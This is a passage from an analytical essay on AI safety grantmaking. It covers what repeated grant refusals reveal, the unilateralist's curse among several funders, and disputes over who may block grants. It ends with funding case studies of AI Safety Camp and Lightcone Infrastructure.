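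Borrowers who searched more also paid higher interest rates, even though shopping around is supposed to find lower ones. But among borrowers whom lenders rarely reject, those who searched more got lower rates. So the worse results in the wider group seem to come from rejection rather than from shopping around itself. For Dorota, this would mean that five refusals might count against her project, but applying to five funders at once would not.

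If grants work like loans, the newest funders have the most reason to worry. GTR's early applicants, for example, probably include many people whom older funders had already refused. In the ten-funder example, an eleventh funder that received only the others' rejects would see 479 weak projects and, on average, 0.2 good ones. The real pool of rejected projects must be much better, because real funders run out of money before they run out of good projects and new researchers keep arriving.

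Shaffer's remedy for banks is a shared test. With 20 banks, a shared test that is right 53% of the time leads to the same loss rate as separate tests that are each right 90% of the time, because rejected borrowers can't try again at another bank. But this comparison counts only the bad loans, and the shared test also permanently turns away 47% of good borrowers. Once Shaffer counts profits as well, the answer depends on how many good borrowers there are and how much the bad ones cost. When 90% of borrowers are good and the bad ones repay 80% of what they owe, the shared test has to be about 90% accurate to be worth using. AI safety funders who believe that a few rare successes matter enormously are closer to this case, even though most of their applicants may be weak.

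### Papers and proposals that try again

A borrower's finances rarely change between one bank and the next, but a researcher can fix problems before applying to another funder. The evidence from science is therefore less discouraging.

The largest study, *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns*, published in *Science*, is about journal articles. Calcagno (2012) recounts that the study began when the ecologist Vincent Calcagno had a paper rejected six or seven times in a row and wondered how common this was. The survey asked researchers by email whether the journal that published their article was their first choice and, if not, which one they had tried before. It asked about more than 200,000 biology articles published between 2006 and 2008, and the replies gave histories for about 80,000 articles in 923 journals.

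About 75% of the articles appeared in the first journal their authors tried. Articles that another journal had rejected were cited more on average than first-choice articles from the same journal and year, and were about 15% less likely to have one citation or none. If a rejection were a lasting sign of weakness, the rejected articles should have been cited less.

Calcagno favors the explanation that reviewers' comments and extra months of work improved the papers. A reader of Calcagno's account suggested another explanation, that authors who think they have something important start with a more ambitious journal and are sometimes right about their work even when the journal rejects it. If so, a rejection is partly a sign that someone aimed high. An AI safety researcher who first applies to a very demanding funder might likewise have a better project than one who never tries one.

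The finding has serious limits. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the Flow of Rejected Manuscripts* (2012) points out that the survey covered only published papers, so it missed those that authors gave up on after several rejections. Only 37% of authors replied, and those with a rejection to report may have been less willing to reply. One reader commenting on the article called the citation effect tiny and thought it had almost no predictive power for an individual paper. So the study is good evidence that a rejected paper later accepted by another journal is no worse than the other papers in that journal, but it doesn't show that rejected papers in general are as good as accepted ones.

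For grants, the most useful follow-up study comes from French hospitals. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* (Decullier, Huot and Chapuis, 2014) traced 481 clinical research projects submitted to one national programme in 2000, of which the programme funded 101. Eight to ten years later, the researchers asked the lead investigators what had become of each project, including those the programme had refused.

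There were answers about 279 refused projects, and 73 of these had money from somewhere else: 36 from another year of the same programme and 37 from a different source. Lack of money stopped many of the others. Only 40% of the refused projects started, compared with 90% of the funded ones.

Investigators had published results from 61% of the refused projects that started and 63% of the funded ones, with almost the same average number of papers. By this measure, the panel did not pick out the projects that would do better, though its decision strongly affected which ones started.

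Publication is a crude measure, because a paper that changes how doctors treat a disease counts the same as one that nobody reads. The refused projects that started were also a selected group, since their investigators had found other money or were determined enough to go ahead without it. Fewer of the refused applicants replied (73%, against 86% of the funded ones), so some failures may be missing. Even so, a donor who ruled out everything the French programme had turned down would have passed over 66 projects that went on to publish.

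Some refused applications also come closer to funding than others. At the US National Institutes of Health, a panel usually discusses only the applications that look strongest on a first reading. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* followed first-time applicants whom the agency had turned down for its main research grant. Of those whose application the panel had discussed, 53.8% eventually won funding for the same project, compared with 27.3% of the others. Part of the gap arises because people with undiscussed applications were half as likely to try again, and the study covers only one agency. Still, it suggests that it is worth knowing how far an application got, which Dorota's email doesn't mention.

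### How much reviewers know

A refusal can't contain more information than the reviewer had. If funders kept the ordinary bar but their reviews were as unreliable as those at the worst of the four Norwegian funders, one refusal would lower the chance that a project is good from 20% to only 15%, and three refusals would lower it to 8%.

Reliability can be low even when reviewers mostly agree. Reviewers at that Norwegian funder gave the most similar scores of the four. Hesselberg and colleagues explain that the applications there were so close in quality that even small disagreements outweighed the differences between them. The same could easily happen to AI safety projects near a funder's cutoff, where a refusal might depend on half a point from one reviewer.

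Reviewers may agree more easily about bad proposals than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Taken at face value, this means that a hopeless project will be refused everywhere while an excellent one gets mixed decisions, so a long unbroken run of refusals is stronger evidence of a weak project than the first one or two. But some of the gap arises because the study's imaginary funding line left a much wider range of scores below it than above. Two reviewers could therefore score a poor application very differently and still both reject it. The reviewers' scores in fact differed more on the poor applications than on the good ones.

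Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of research on health grants which concluded that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance." AI safety funders might do better, since some of them know the applicants personally and have seen their earlier work. The LTFF's most persuasive refusals drew on this kind of knowledge. A fund that has already paid someone and seen no results has evidence that an outside panel would lack.

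### AI safety projects that succeeded after a refusal

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of AI safety projects that one funder refused and others later judged successful. There are only anecdotes, and most of them don't quite fit that description. The early grant for Robert Miles's videos is close, but the fund's account doesn't mention any other funder turning Miles down. One of the people behind Manifold, a prediction-market company, wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator rejected it before Astral Codex Ten gave it a grant. Manifold went on to succeed, but it isn't an AI safety project.

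Anecdotes like these would be misleading even if there were more of them. People are more likely to talk about a rejection if they later succeeded. Funders have the opposite bias, since they remember the disasters they avoided and may never hear about the good projects they turned down.

The French study is a fairly inexpensive model for getting better evidence. It needed a complete list of applicants, a gap of eight to ten years, and patient research assistants. The LTFF left 615 applications unfunded in the year to March 2023 alone. If its refused applicants replied at the same rate as the French ones, a survey would get about 450 replies.

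## What if the refused project could do harm?

Most refused projects would at worst waste the grant. But suppose ten funders receive an application from the group in the earlier example that wants to publish code for stripping the safeguards from AI models. Nine refuse because they expect the code to do more harm than good, but the tenth disagrees and funds it. The group then publishes the code, so the nine refusals don't prevent the damage, which can far exceed the amount of the grant.

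### The most optimistic funder decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did, believing a few could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. If other landowners had considered the idea and decided against it, their caution made no difference.

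The unilateralist's curse can arise only when several people can each take the same step alone, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would do good. Their errors must be at least partly independent, and the step's value can't depend on who takes it. Nobody has to be selfish or reckless. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for the world and is as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. But whether the step is taken depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many honest estimates is usually too high.

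Grants fit these conditions fairly well. A $60,000 project needs only one funder to agree, though an organisation that needs $5m a year may need several. Which funder pays can matter a little, since a careful one might require the group to show its code to developers first. Some groups would go ahead without any grant.

Suppose a project's true value is −1, where zero means it does as much good as harm. Each funder's estimate is the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a funder pays if its estimate is above zero. A single funder mistakenly funds the project when its noise exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. The formula for many funders gives a 58% chance that at least one of five pays, and an 82% chance with ten.

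The curse mostly affects projects whose harm is hard to see. If a project's true value is −3 and the noise is the same, the chance that at least one of ten funders supports it is only about 1%. But if the funders are also three times as uncertain, the chance is back to 82%. The harm from a plan to publish dangerous code may be large enough for funders to notice, but the harm from a clumsy lobbying campaign that annoys a few legislators probably isn't.

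### Talking, deferring and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for the funders to talk before anyone pays. If five funders averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would fund the −1 project about 1% of the time. But talking takes time, and a funder may not know who else has the application. Sometimes the details are dangerous to share. People also keep disagreeing after they have heard each other out.

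The funders could instead agree to defer to the group, even when they privately disagree. They could hold a vote, follow an existing law or custom, or try to imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together at the Asilomar conference the following February. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because someone chosen for their height is no more optimistic, on average, than anyone else.

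The third remedy needs no contact between funders. Each of the five can raise its bar from 0 to about 0.83, which brings the chance that any of them funds the −1 project back to 16%. With ten funders, the bar has to be about 1.12. Bostrom and colleagues use somewhat different assumptions, with the true values of projects spread evenly on both sides of zero, and find that the best bar is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four.

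It helps to compare what these rules do to a good project, one with a true value of +1.

| How five independent funders decide | Harmful project (−1) gets money | Good project (+1) gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can fund it | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Any one can fund it, with the bar at 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| One of them decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 97% |
| They act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |
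| All five must approve | Almost 0% | 42% |

Giving every funder a veto would be a poor remedy. The last row shows that the good project would then go unfunded 58% of the time, exactly as often as the harmful one gets funded when any funder can pay. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides.

The other rows depend heavily on the funders' errors being independent. If all five rely on the same referee and reach the same estimate, averaging their estimates doesn't reduce the error. With the higher bar, the good project would then be funded only 57% of the time.

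Raising the bar can also lead to circular reasoning, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains. Suppose a funder likes a project but, to allow for the winner's curse, assumes that every other funder has refused it. It infers that they all saw something wrong with the project, so it refuses too. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their refusals reveal nothing about the project, so the funder might as well trust its first impression. If they all do that, their refusals become informative again, and the reasoning starts over.

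The post's solution is for each enthusiast to go ahead only some of the time. If 15 people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and good and harmful projects are equally likely, each person with a favourable impression should act about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful project then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression, but the group misses 18% of good projects. A majority vote would misjudge either kind only about 2% of the time. The example shows how much better it is to talk than to guess what the others are thinking, even though no foundation is going to decide grants at random.

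### When caution is worth it

Many valuable things began with someone acting against everyone else's judgment. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually been beneficial.

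I think their best reply would be that people may have been too deferential to authority for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. But this argument would probably be persuasive only case by case.

Some AI safety funders already treat the lack of an LTFF grant as a warning sign, and urging them to defer even more could leave good projects unfunded.

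Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often manages the problem on its own. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur should know that most start-ups fail, but it is still good that people start them.

Armstrong argues that the curse matters most when nothing later will catch the mistake, such as when there is a small chance of disaster, regulation is weak, or the technology is new. Future AI combines all three. Individual AI safety grants vary a lot more in whether mistakes can be caught later. If Dorota's experiment is flawed, other researchers can find out by trying to reproduce it, and little is lost, but harmful code can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it.

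### Zabel and Woods

In 2023 Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an AI safety group, announced a programme that would show each application to more than 50 funders. Woods wanted to encourage people whom one funder had refused. She wrote on Facebook that evaluation is noisy and that even the best funders make mistakes or see the world differently from the applicant.

Claire Zabel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, agreed but pointed out that a refused project might be harmful, and that with enough applications "eventually someone will fund the harmful project." According to *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Zabel thought a substantial fraction of refused applications, though very far from all, looked harmful in expectation and not just poor value.

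Zabel had read many applications, so this testimony is useful, but it includes no figures and covers longtermist projects in general, not only AI safety. A funder's impression of harm is also as noisy as its impression of benefit. If the projects' true values are spread as in the paper's model, a quarter of those that look harmful to one evaluator would do good.

Woods answered that the donors were already giving money away separately, so a shared list might lead them to better projects. Nonlinear also planned channels where funders could discuss applicants, which would expose worries they would otherwise keep private. Woods added that big funders, too, could miss harms or see harms that weren't there, and doubted that more than half of 100 informed people would often agree that a given project was harmful.

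If Woods is right about that, a majority rule would rarely block anything, so Nonlinear would have had little to lose by adopting one. One commenter proposed a milder rule, under which a random panel of three would hold back an application only if all three thought it harmful. With the numbers used above, this panel would cut the −1 project's chance of being funded by at least one of five funders from 58% to 23%, and would stop only 0.4% of +1 projects.

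Open discussion might catch fewer harmful projects than Woods hoped. Another comment explained that an evaluator can stop reading once a project is clearly below the bar, often long before being sure that it is harmful. Telling 50 funders that a project is harmful would take more work and might make an enemy.

Neither side had much evidence. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the past year. Woods replied that the most common case was a project that got some money but less than it needed.

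### Does the argument just protect big funders?

Two other people in the thread objected to this reasoning. Larissa had become sceptical of people who warn about harm from others' projects, because the warning seemed to serve as an argument for giving control to a small group whose record wasn't strong enough to justify it. Kerry alleged that people had "weaponized" the argument to concentrate funding in Open Philanthropy and its allies. Kerry considered this dangerous because Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI and had connections to Anthropic. Kerry thought it would be better to tell donors about the risks and trust them to decide.

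A commenter who sided with Zabel replied that the large funders were probably catching the most dangerous projects, and doing so better than an open network would. The commenter mainly feared that entrepreneurs would take their usual risks in a field where some mistakes are permanent, and considered false alarms safer than missed dangers.

The objection is a good reason to be suspicious when a large funder makes this argument, but the arithmetic doesn't favour large funders. In the table, letting one funder decide for everyone is worse than a majority vote among five equal funders, and it loses far more good projects than five separate funders with higher bars. A big foundation can also be the optimist who goes ahead alone, as happened with OpenAI if Kerry was right.

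### Are grants like seed investments?

Woods compared AI safety funding to assessing start-ups. One of the people behind Manifold and Manifund made the same comparison in a comment on the LTFF manager's list of refusals, arguing that an investor in very young companies will happily lose money on 99 of them to avoid missing the one that becomes Facebook. Another commenter replied that such an investor can lose only the money, whereas a grant might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or for work by someone with poor judgement about dangerous information.

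The first commenter then invented two sets of 100 projects to show what the disagreement depends on. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest have little effect, so funding everything gains 600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything loses 1,000. The commenter thought the first set was closer to reality and that the best projects often don't look good at the start.

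These two beliefs matter in different ways. The table below gives the expected total if each independent funder wrongly backs a harmful project 16% of the time. Each funder recognises an "obvious" success 84% of the time and a "hidden" one only 20% of the time. The totals exclude the cost of the grants.

| Funders | Mild harms, obvious successes | Mild harms, hidden successes | Severe harms, obvious successes | Severe harms, hidden successes |
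|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +780 | +140 | +1,210 | −80 |
| 5 | +770 | +440 | +260 | −390 |
| 10 | +670 | +560 | −470 | −680 |

More funders help only when the harms are mild and the successes are hard to spot. The seed investor has this case in mind, and it may well describe most small research grants. If successes are easy to spot, one funder finds most of them and the others mainly add mistakes. Extra funders make things worse when the harms are as large as the successes, whether or not the successes are easy to spot.

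So the comparison with seed investing could be right for Dorota's experiment but not for a political campaign, and a funder doesn't need one answer for the whole field.

### Who may block a grant?

Two funding platforms took nearly opposite approaches to potentially harmful projects in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make, so it reserves the right to decline any of them, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

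For disputed cases, SFC set up a panel of nine outside organisations and asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The four that agreed to be named were the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and preferred those active in the same area as the proposed grant. Such organisations should know the subject well, but they may also be judging rivals or friends. SFC usually tells SFF's evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only SFC's staff and the funders see which organisation gave which opinion.

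The panel's opinions don't bind SFC. Early messages to evaluators had described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, which SFC now calls a miscommunication caused by its own internal confusion. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. In a September update that Manifund quotes, Ashkie wrote that the round's process had led to "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, and that SFC had not facilitated some of the grants the evaluators recommended. SFC has said it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

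One of the round's evaluators, Zach, had already criticised it in *SFF is very suboptimal*. Most of the complaints were about buggy software, a five-month wait and a workload well beyond the promised 30 hours. But Zach also said that confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy, wasted evaluators' time and left people uncertain. A second evaluator agreed with the post in a comment, and added that SFF had suggested waiting to write about the evaluator's main concern until SFF had a final policy in September. The evaluator didn't name the concern in the comment.

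SFC corrected several details in its reply. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but form opinions on only 50. SFC also promised to interview evaluators and improve its tools. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the same round, called Zach's specific criticisms valid but remained positive about SFF overall. Zach also thought the funding decisions themselves were moderately good.

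In *Lightcone Commons*, the post that launched the platform of the same name, Habryka (2026) instead promises "no mechanism for evaluators or funders to block grants by other funders." Habryka wants people who disagree strongly to use the same platform, criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of projects they both like. Lightcone may refuse to send a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the applicant directly.

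Evaluators can read and challenge each other's reasoning, and a funder who sees a serious warning may reconsider. But funders have no duty to defer to each other, so one who finds the warning unconvincing can still pay. Some donors also appoint regrantors to make immediate grants, and can choose not to have those grants reviewed first, which leaves very little time for anyone to object.

A gatekeeper like SFC can prevent a lot of harm if it screens only for harm. In the invented example with hidden successes and five funders, if a gatekeeper blocks 84% of the harmful projects that reach it and mistakenly blocks 16% of the successes, the total rises from +440 to about +530 when harms are mild, and from −390 to about +860 when they are severe. But if it also turns away projects that merely fail to impress it, and so passes only 20% of the successes, the mild-harm total falls to about +100.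 Disputes over advocacy are difficult partly because people disagree about whether a refusal blocks a harmful project or one that merely failed to impress the gatekeeper.

SFC can refuse only grants it helps to make. An applicant it turns down can go to Lightcone Commons, whose funders include both of SFF's main ones. Even within SFF, a refusal can come too late. In October SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, but that person had already received a fast grant.

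## Can any one funder end a failing research agenda?

Most of the applicants so far have been asking for a first grant. A failing agenda has already had money, often from the same funder for years, and the funder has to decide whether to keep paying. An example is the invented team that has had six years and $4m to try to prove that neural networks will behave safely.

When a team applies for renewal, the funder knows far more than it did at the first application, but a mistake also does more harm. Someone can usually try a wrongly rejected new idea later, whereas people who are wrongly refused a renewal lose their salaries and take other jobs. AI Safety Camp, a mostly online programme in which newcomers join small research teams, ran out of money in early 2024. As it warned its supporters, a programme is hard to restart once the organisers have moved on.

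### What the funder controls

A funder can renew a grant in full, renew part of it or stop. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) renewed part of its support for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records $2.96m over two years. Of this, $2.59m was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

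An exit grant is a final payment that gives researchers time to finish their experiments, write up the results and find other work. It also gives them time to find another funder, so it can prolong the agenda that the first funder wants to end. But without one, a good team may break up before other funders have read its application.

The funder can also attach conditions. It might pay the invented team for one more year and renew again only if the method works on a network ten times larger by a set date. The threat of losing the grant is weak if the team expects another funder to pay after that date. The funder could also match other donors dollar for dollar, which leaves part of the decision to them.

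Finally, though no funder can forbid the work, one that stops supporting it can publicly explain why. Otherwise the next funder may know only that the money ran out.

### How a project outlives its grant

If the team's funder stops paying, the team can live on its reserves or a small bridge grant while it applies elsewhere. It can cut salaries, collect several small grants, or appeal to the public. It can also describe the same work differently, presenting "proofs of neural network safety" as "assurance for AI in power stations" to a funder interested in infrastructure.

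A new description can be honest, since the same work may serve two purposes. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen openly gives donors two reasons to support the camp: it is a cheap way to bring new people into the field, and it is unusually open to unconventional research. A new description becomes a problem when it keeps a funder from learning that the same method has already been funded for six years.

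How well any of this works depends mostly on the budget. Suppose the team has grown and now needs $2m a year, while one of its members would continue alone for $60,000. The table shows how many grants each would need from four kinds of funder. The regrantor figure is the top of the $5,000 to $50,000 range Manifund gave for its 2025 programme.

| Source | Size of one grant | Grants needed for $60,000 | Grants needed for $2m |
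|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | $20,000 at most | 3 | 100 |
| A Manifund regrantor | $50,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $150,000, the top of its usual range | 1 | 14 |
| SFF main round | $550,000 on average | 1 | 4 |

The solo researcher may need only one funder to say yes, so ten independent funders, each with the earlier 5% error rate, would keep a failing agenda going 40% of the time. Even on the generous assumption that each funder could give the organisation $500,000, it would need four of the ten to say yes, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

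So a large budget works like the committee rule described earlier and has the same drawback. If each funder has a 50% chance of recognising a good organisation, about one good organisation in six fails to get the four approvals it needs, while a good solo researcher almost always gets the one approval they need.

An organisation can get around the limit by shrinking. If it cuts its budget to $500,000, it needs only one funder to say yes, and its chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 40%. Or it can close and leave one member working on the method alone. The limit therefore constrains organisations much more than ideas. This may be reasonable, because the $60,000 for one person is only 3% of $2m. The field can spend most of the money elsewhere and still fund the method cheaply in case everyone else was wrong about it.

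How long the solo researcher can continue depends on whether funders change their minds. If all ten judge the agenda from scratch each year, it survives for another eight months on average, compared with less than three weeks with only one funder. But a donor who said yes last year will probably say yes again, so a researcher with one loyal supporter can continue until that person loses patience.

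Funders other than the largest can also afford $2m. In 2024 Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, decided to leave several areas. The discussion below *An update from Good Ventures* shows that one was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Eleos AI, which works on this question, grew out of a $7,200 regrant in October 2023 that paid for five weeks of its founder's time, according to Manifund, which says it has since raised more than $2m from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview.

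### Why lenders rescue bad projects

A project has a soft budget constraint if it can reasonably expect someone to rescue it when its money runs out. The economist János Kornai developed the idea to explain why state firms in socialist economies stayed so inefficient. Their managers knew that the state would cover any losses. A research group has the same problem if it hires eight people with enough money for five because it expects that its funders won't let the work collapse halfway.

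Maskin (1996) considers one ideological explanation for why socialist governments kept funding failing enterprises, which is that they had committed themselves to full employment. But Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can also end up funding failing projects.

In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. The bank can't tell them apart when it makes the first loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period costs $100,000. After the first period, a poor project has earned nothing. Finishing it costs another $100,000 and gives some chance of a $320,000 payoff.

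The bank can raise that chance by supervising the project closely, which costs $32,000 for a 40% chance and $128,000 for an 80% chance. The bank does best at 80%, where it expects $256,000 from the payoff and has $128,000 left after paying for supervision.

The $128,000 return is less than the $200,000 the two periods cost, so the bank would never knowingly have started the project. But the first $100,000 is gone whatever the bank does. Spending another $100,000 to get $128,000 is a good deal, so the bank pays. People with poor projects can work this out in advance, and they apply because they expect a rescue.

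Now suppose the first bank has run out of money and needs a second bank to pay for the rescue. The second bank can't see how carefully the first has supervised.

1. If the second bank expects an 80% chance of success, it asks for $125,000 of the payoff, so that it gets its $100,000 back on average.
2. The first bank now gains less from a success, so it supervises less, and the chance falls to 49%.
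3. The second bank foresees this and asks for $205,000. That weakens the first bank's incentive again, and the chance falls to 29%.
4. To break even, the second bank would now need $348,000, which is more than the whole payoff, so it refuses.

The rescue falls through. People with poor projects expect this and don't apply. With less extreme numbers, the two banks might still reach a deal, but supervision would be weaker than with one bank, and a rescue would be less likely to be profitable. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention that dispersed lending discourages rescues for the simpler reason that two lenders are harder to bring to an agreement than one.

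In a fuller version of the model, investors can form banks of any size. When only a large bank would find a rescue worthwhile, small banks drive large ones out of business, because people with poor projects avoid banks that can't rescue them. A bank's available cash matters more than its size. Similarly, a fund that spends its whole budget every year is more believable than a funder with $1bn when it says that it won't renew a grant.

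The problem gets worse when a lender also counts the borrower's benefit, because it then has another reason to continue and will rescue even more projects. Charitable funders may do the same if they worry about what will happen to a grantee's staff.

Hard budgets can also discourage valuable long projects, though. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which takes two periods and is extremely valuable. After one period it looks exactly like a poor one, so small banks abandon both. Capable people expect this and choose quick projects of moderate value instead. The economy can get stuck with small banks and quick projects even if almost everyone is capable and everyone would do better with large, patient banks and long projects.

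In AI safety research too, a method that will eventually work on large networks may look the same after three years as one that never will. A group that depends on a series of small grants also has good reason to choose work that will look finished by the next deadline.

### When more funders make rescue easier

The model is about projects that nobody should have started but are worth finishing once half done. A failing agenda is, by definition, no longer worth continuing. Soft budgets can explain how a team gets years into a poor project, but a funder that keeps paying for an agenda once it is failing has usually misjudged it.

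The second bank refuses because it has to share the payoff and can't trust the first bank's supervision. A grantmaker doesn't take a share of the payoff, so if it cares about what the field learns, it can count the full value of a finished result, whoever paid for the earlier years. It should also ignore the $4m already spent. If the team asks a new funder for $300,000 to finish, and that funder thinks the result would be worth $400,000, it will pay, even if the first funder had threatened to let the project die.

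With ten possible newcomers, only the most optimistic one has to believe this. More funders then make a rescue more likely, which is the opposite of what happens in the model.

The model also assumes that people with poor projects end up worse off if the bank cuts them off after one period than if they had never applied. Otherwise the threat of being cut off doesn't deter them, and they apply however many banks there are. A researcher who gets a year's salary for interesting work has usually gained something even if the grant ends, but someone who left a good job to found an organisation, hired four people and signed a lease may end up worse off.

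So the model fits best when a rescue is large enough to need several funders, the first funder contributes a lot besides money (such as computing power or close technical advice), and each funder wants credit for its own successes. It describes the $2m organisation better than it does the solo researcher, who was already harder to stop.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's trouble began with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had paid for some of the camp's grants. The camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return it. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator left. The other two organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

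The LTFF had supported earlier camps but refused this time. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the application, explained why in a public comment. Habryka was happy with the past grants but thought the people leading the new research projects were markedly worse than in earlier years, and was unexcited by almost all of their ideas. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams but decided there were too few of them.

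In January 2024 the organisers appealed to the public. One former participant had already given €5,000, and five more donors offered a total of $7,000 through Manifund, which the camp would receive only if the total there reached $28,000. The former participant called the lack of funding "insane" and said that about four of the six people on their current research team had attended a camp.

A sceptical commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason. The commenter pointed out that recent camps had produced few papers, and that the strongest applicants could now choose more prestigious programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with established researchers. Linsefors replied that the camp was meant for people MATS misses, and that most of its value came from training them, which a count of the camp's own papers leaves out.

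The appeal worked. By Ellen's account, the camp raised $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in fast grants from SFF's Speculators. SFF did not give the camp a main grant, saying that it had around 100 projects to consider and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community around LessWrong. The camp later found enough money to cover back pay and salaries for the tenth edition, which drew 405 applications.

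For the eleventh edition, Ellen published what the organisers could do at different funding levels. With $15,000, the two organisers would not run a full programme but would support ten projects while living on $18,000 each. With $40,000 they could run 25 projects, and with $300,000 they could run 40 and pay stipends. They raised $45,115.

Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, gave $1,000 to reward the camp's past work but was reluctant to give much more. Chen was puzzled that other donors weren't keener, and wondered whether the camp had declined, as Habryka thought, or had just become worse at fundraising. Chen also disliked the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI development, and noted that Linsefors was stepping back. At least one later donor, then, clearly knew of Habryka's public explanation, though it was only one of several reasons to hesitate.

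Years of uncertain funding had hurt AI Safety Camp. Ellen told donors that stable funding would make the camps better, because organisers could commit fully and plan ahead. By early 2026 the camp had run eleven editions, and SFF was matching donations to the twelfth edition dollar for dollar. Ellen reported in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that $90,000 of the match was still available, and a later appeal by AI Safety Camp gave the figure as $50,000, so donors had probably given about $40,000 in between.

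### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure lost far more money. Its November 2024 appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, describes it as the main provider of infrastructure for the rationality and AI safety communities. Its annual spending fell from about $8m to about $3m during 2023.

Good Ventures' withdrawal was only part of the reason. FTX's grantmaking fund had been another of Lightcone's three big supporters, and after FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what the fund had given it. Jaan Tallinn and the company behind SFF helped pay for that settlement. In return, for some years Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone. Lightcone estimated that it had lost about five-sixths of its 2022 funding altogether.

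The two sides give different but compatible accounts of Good Ventures' decision. Lightcone Infrastructure said that Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendation to fund it, and that Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. Lightcone added that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that every area takes some of a donor's limited energy, and that this energy is harder to give without conviction. He also hoped that a wider group of donors would take over the areas Good Ventures was leaving and so share the non-financial burdens. Neither side said that Lightcone's work had failed.

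Individual donors kept Lightcone running. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1m each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone also earned more by renting out its campus. It had expected the campus to need about $1m a year in donations, but budgeted for it to break even in 2025.

When Lightcone appealed for funds in November 2024, it had only about $200,000 in the bank and needed about $3m for the next year. It had raised just over $2.1m by 19 January 2025. With less than $2m, it would probably have had to close or make very large cuts. A year later it was asking for another $2m. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on one donation platform, shows $1,457,155 raised.

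So an organisation can replace a departing funder even at this size, but Lightcone had unusual advantages. LessWrong has around three million visitors a year, some of them rich, who see the fundraising appeal on the site. The hypothetical team working on proofs about neural networks has no such audience.

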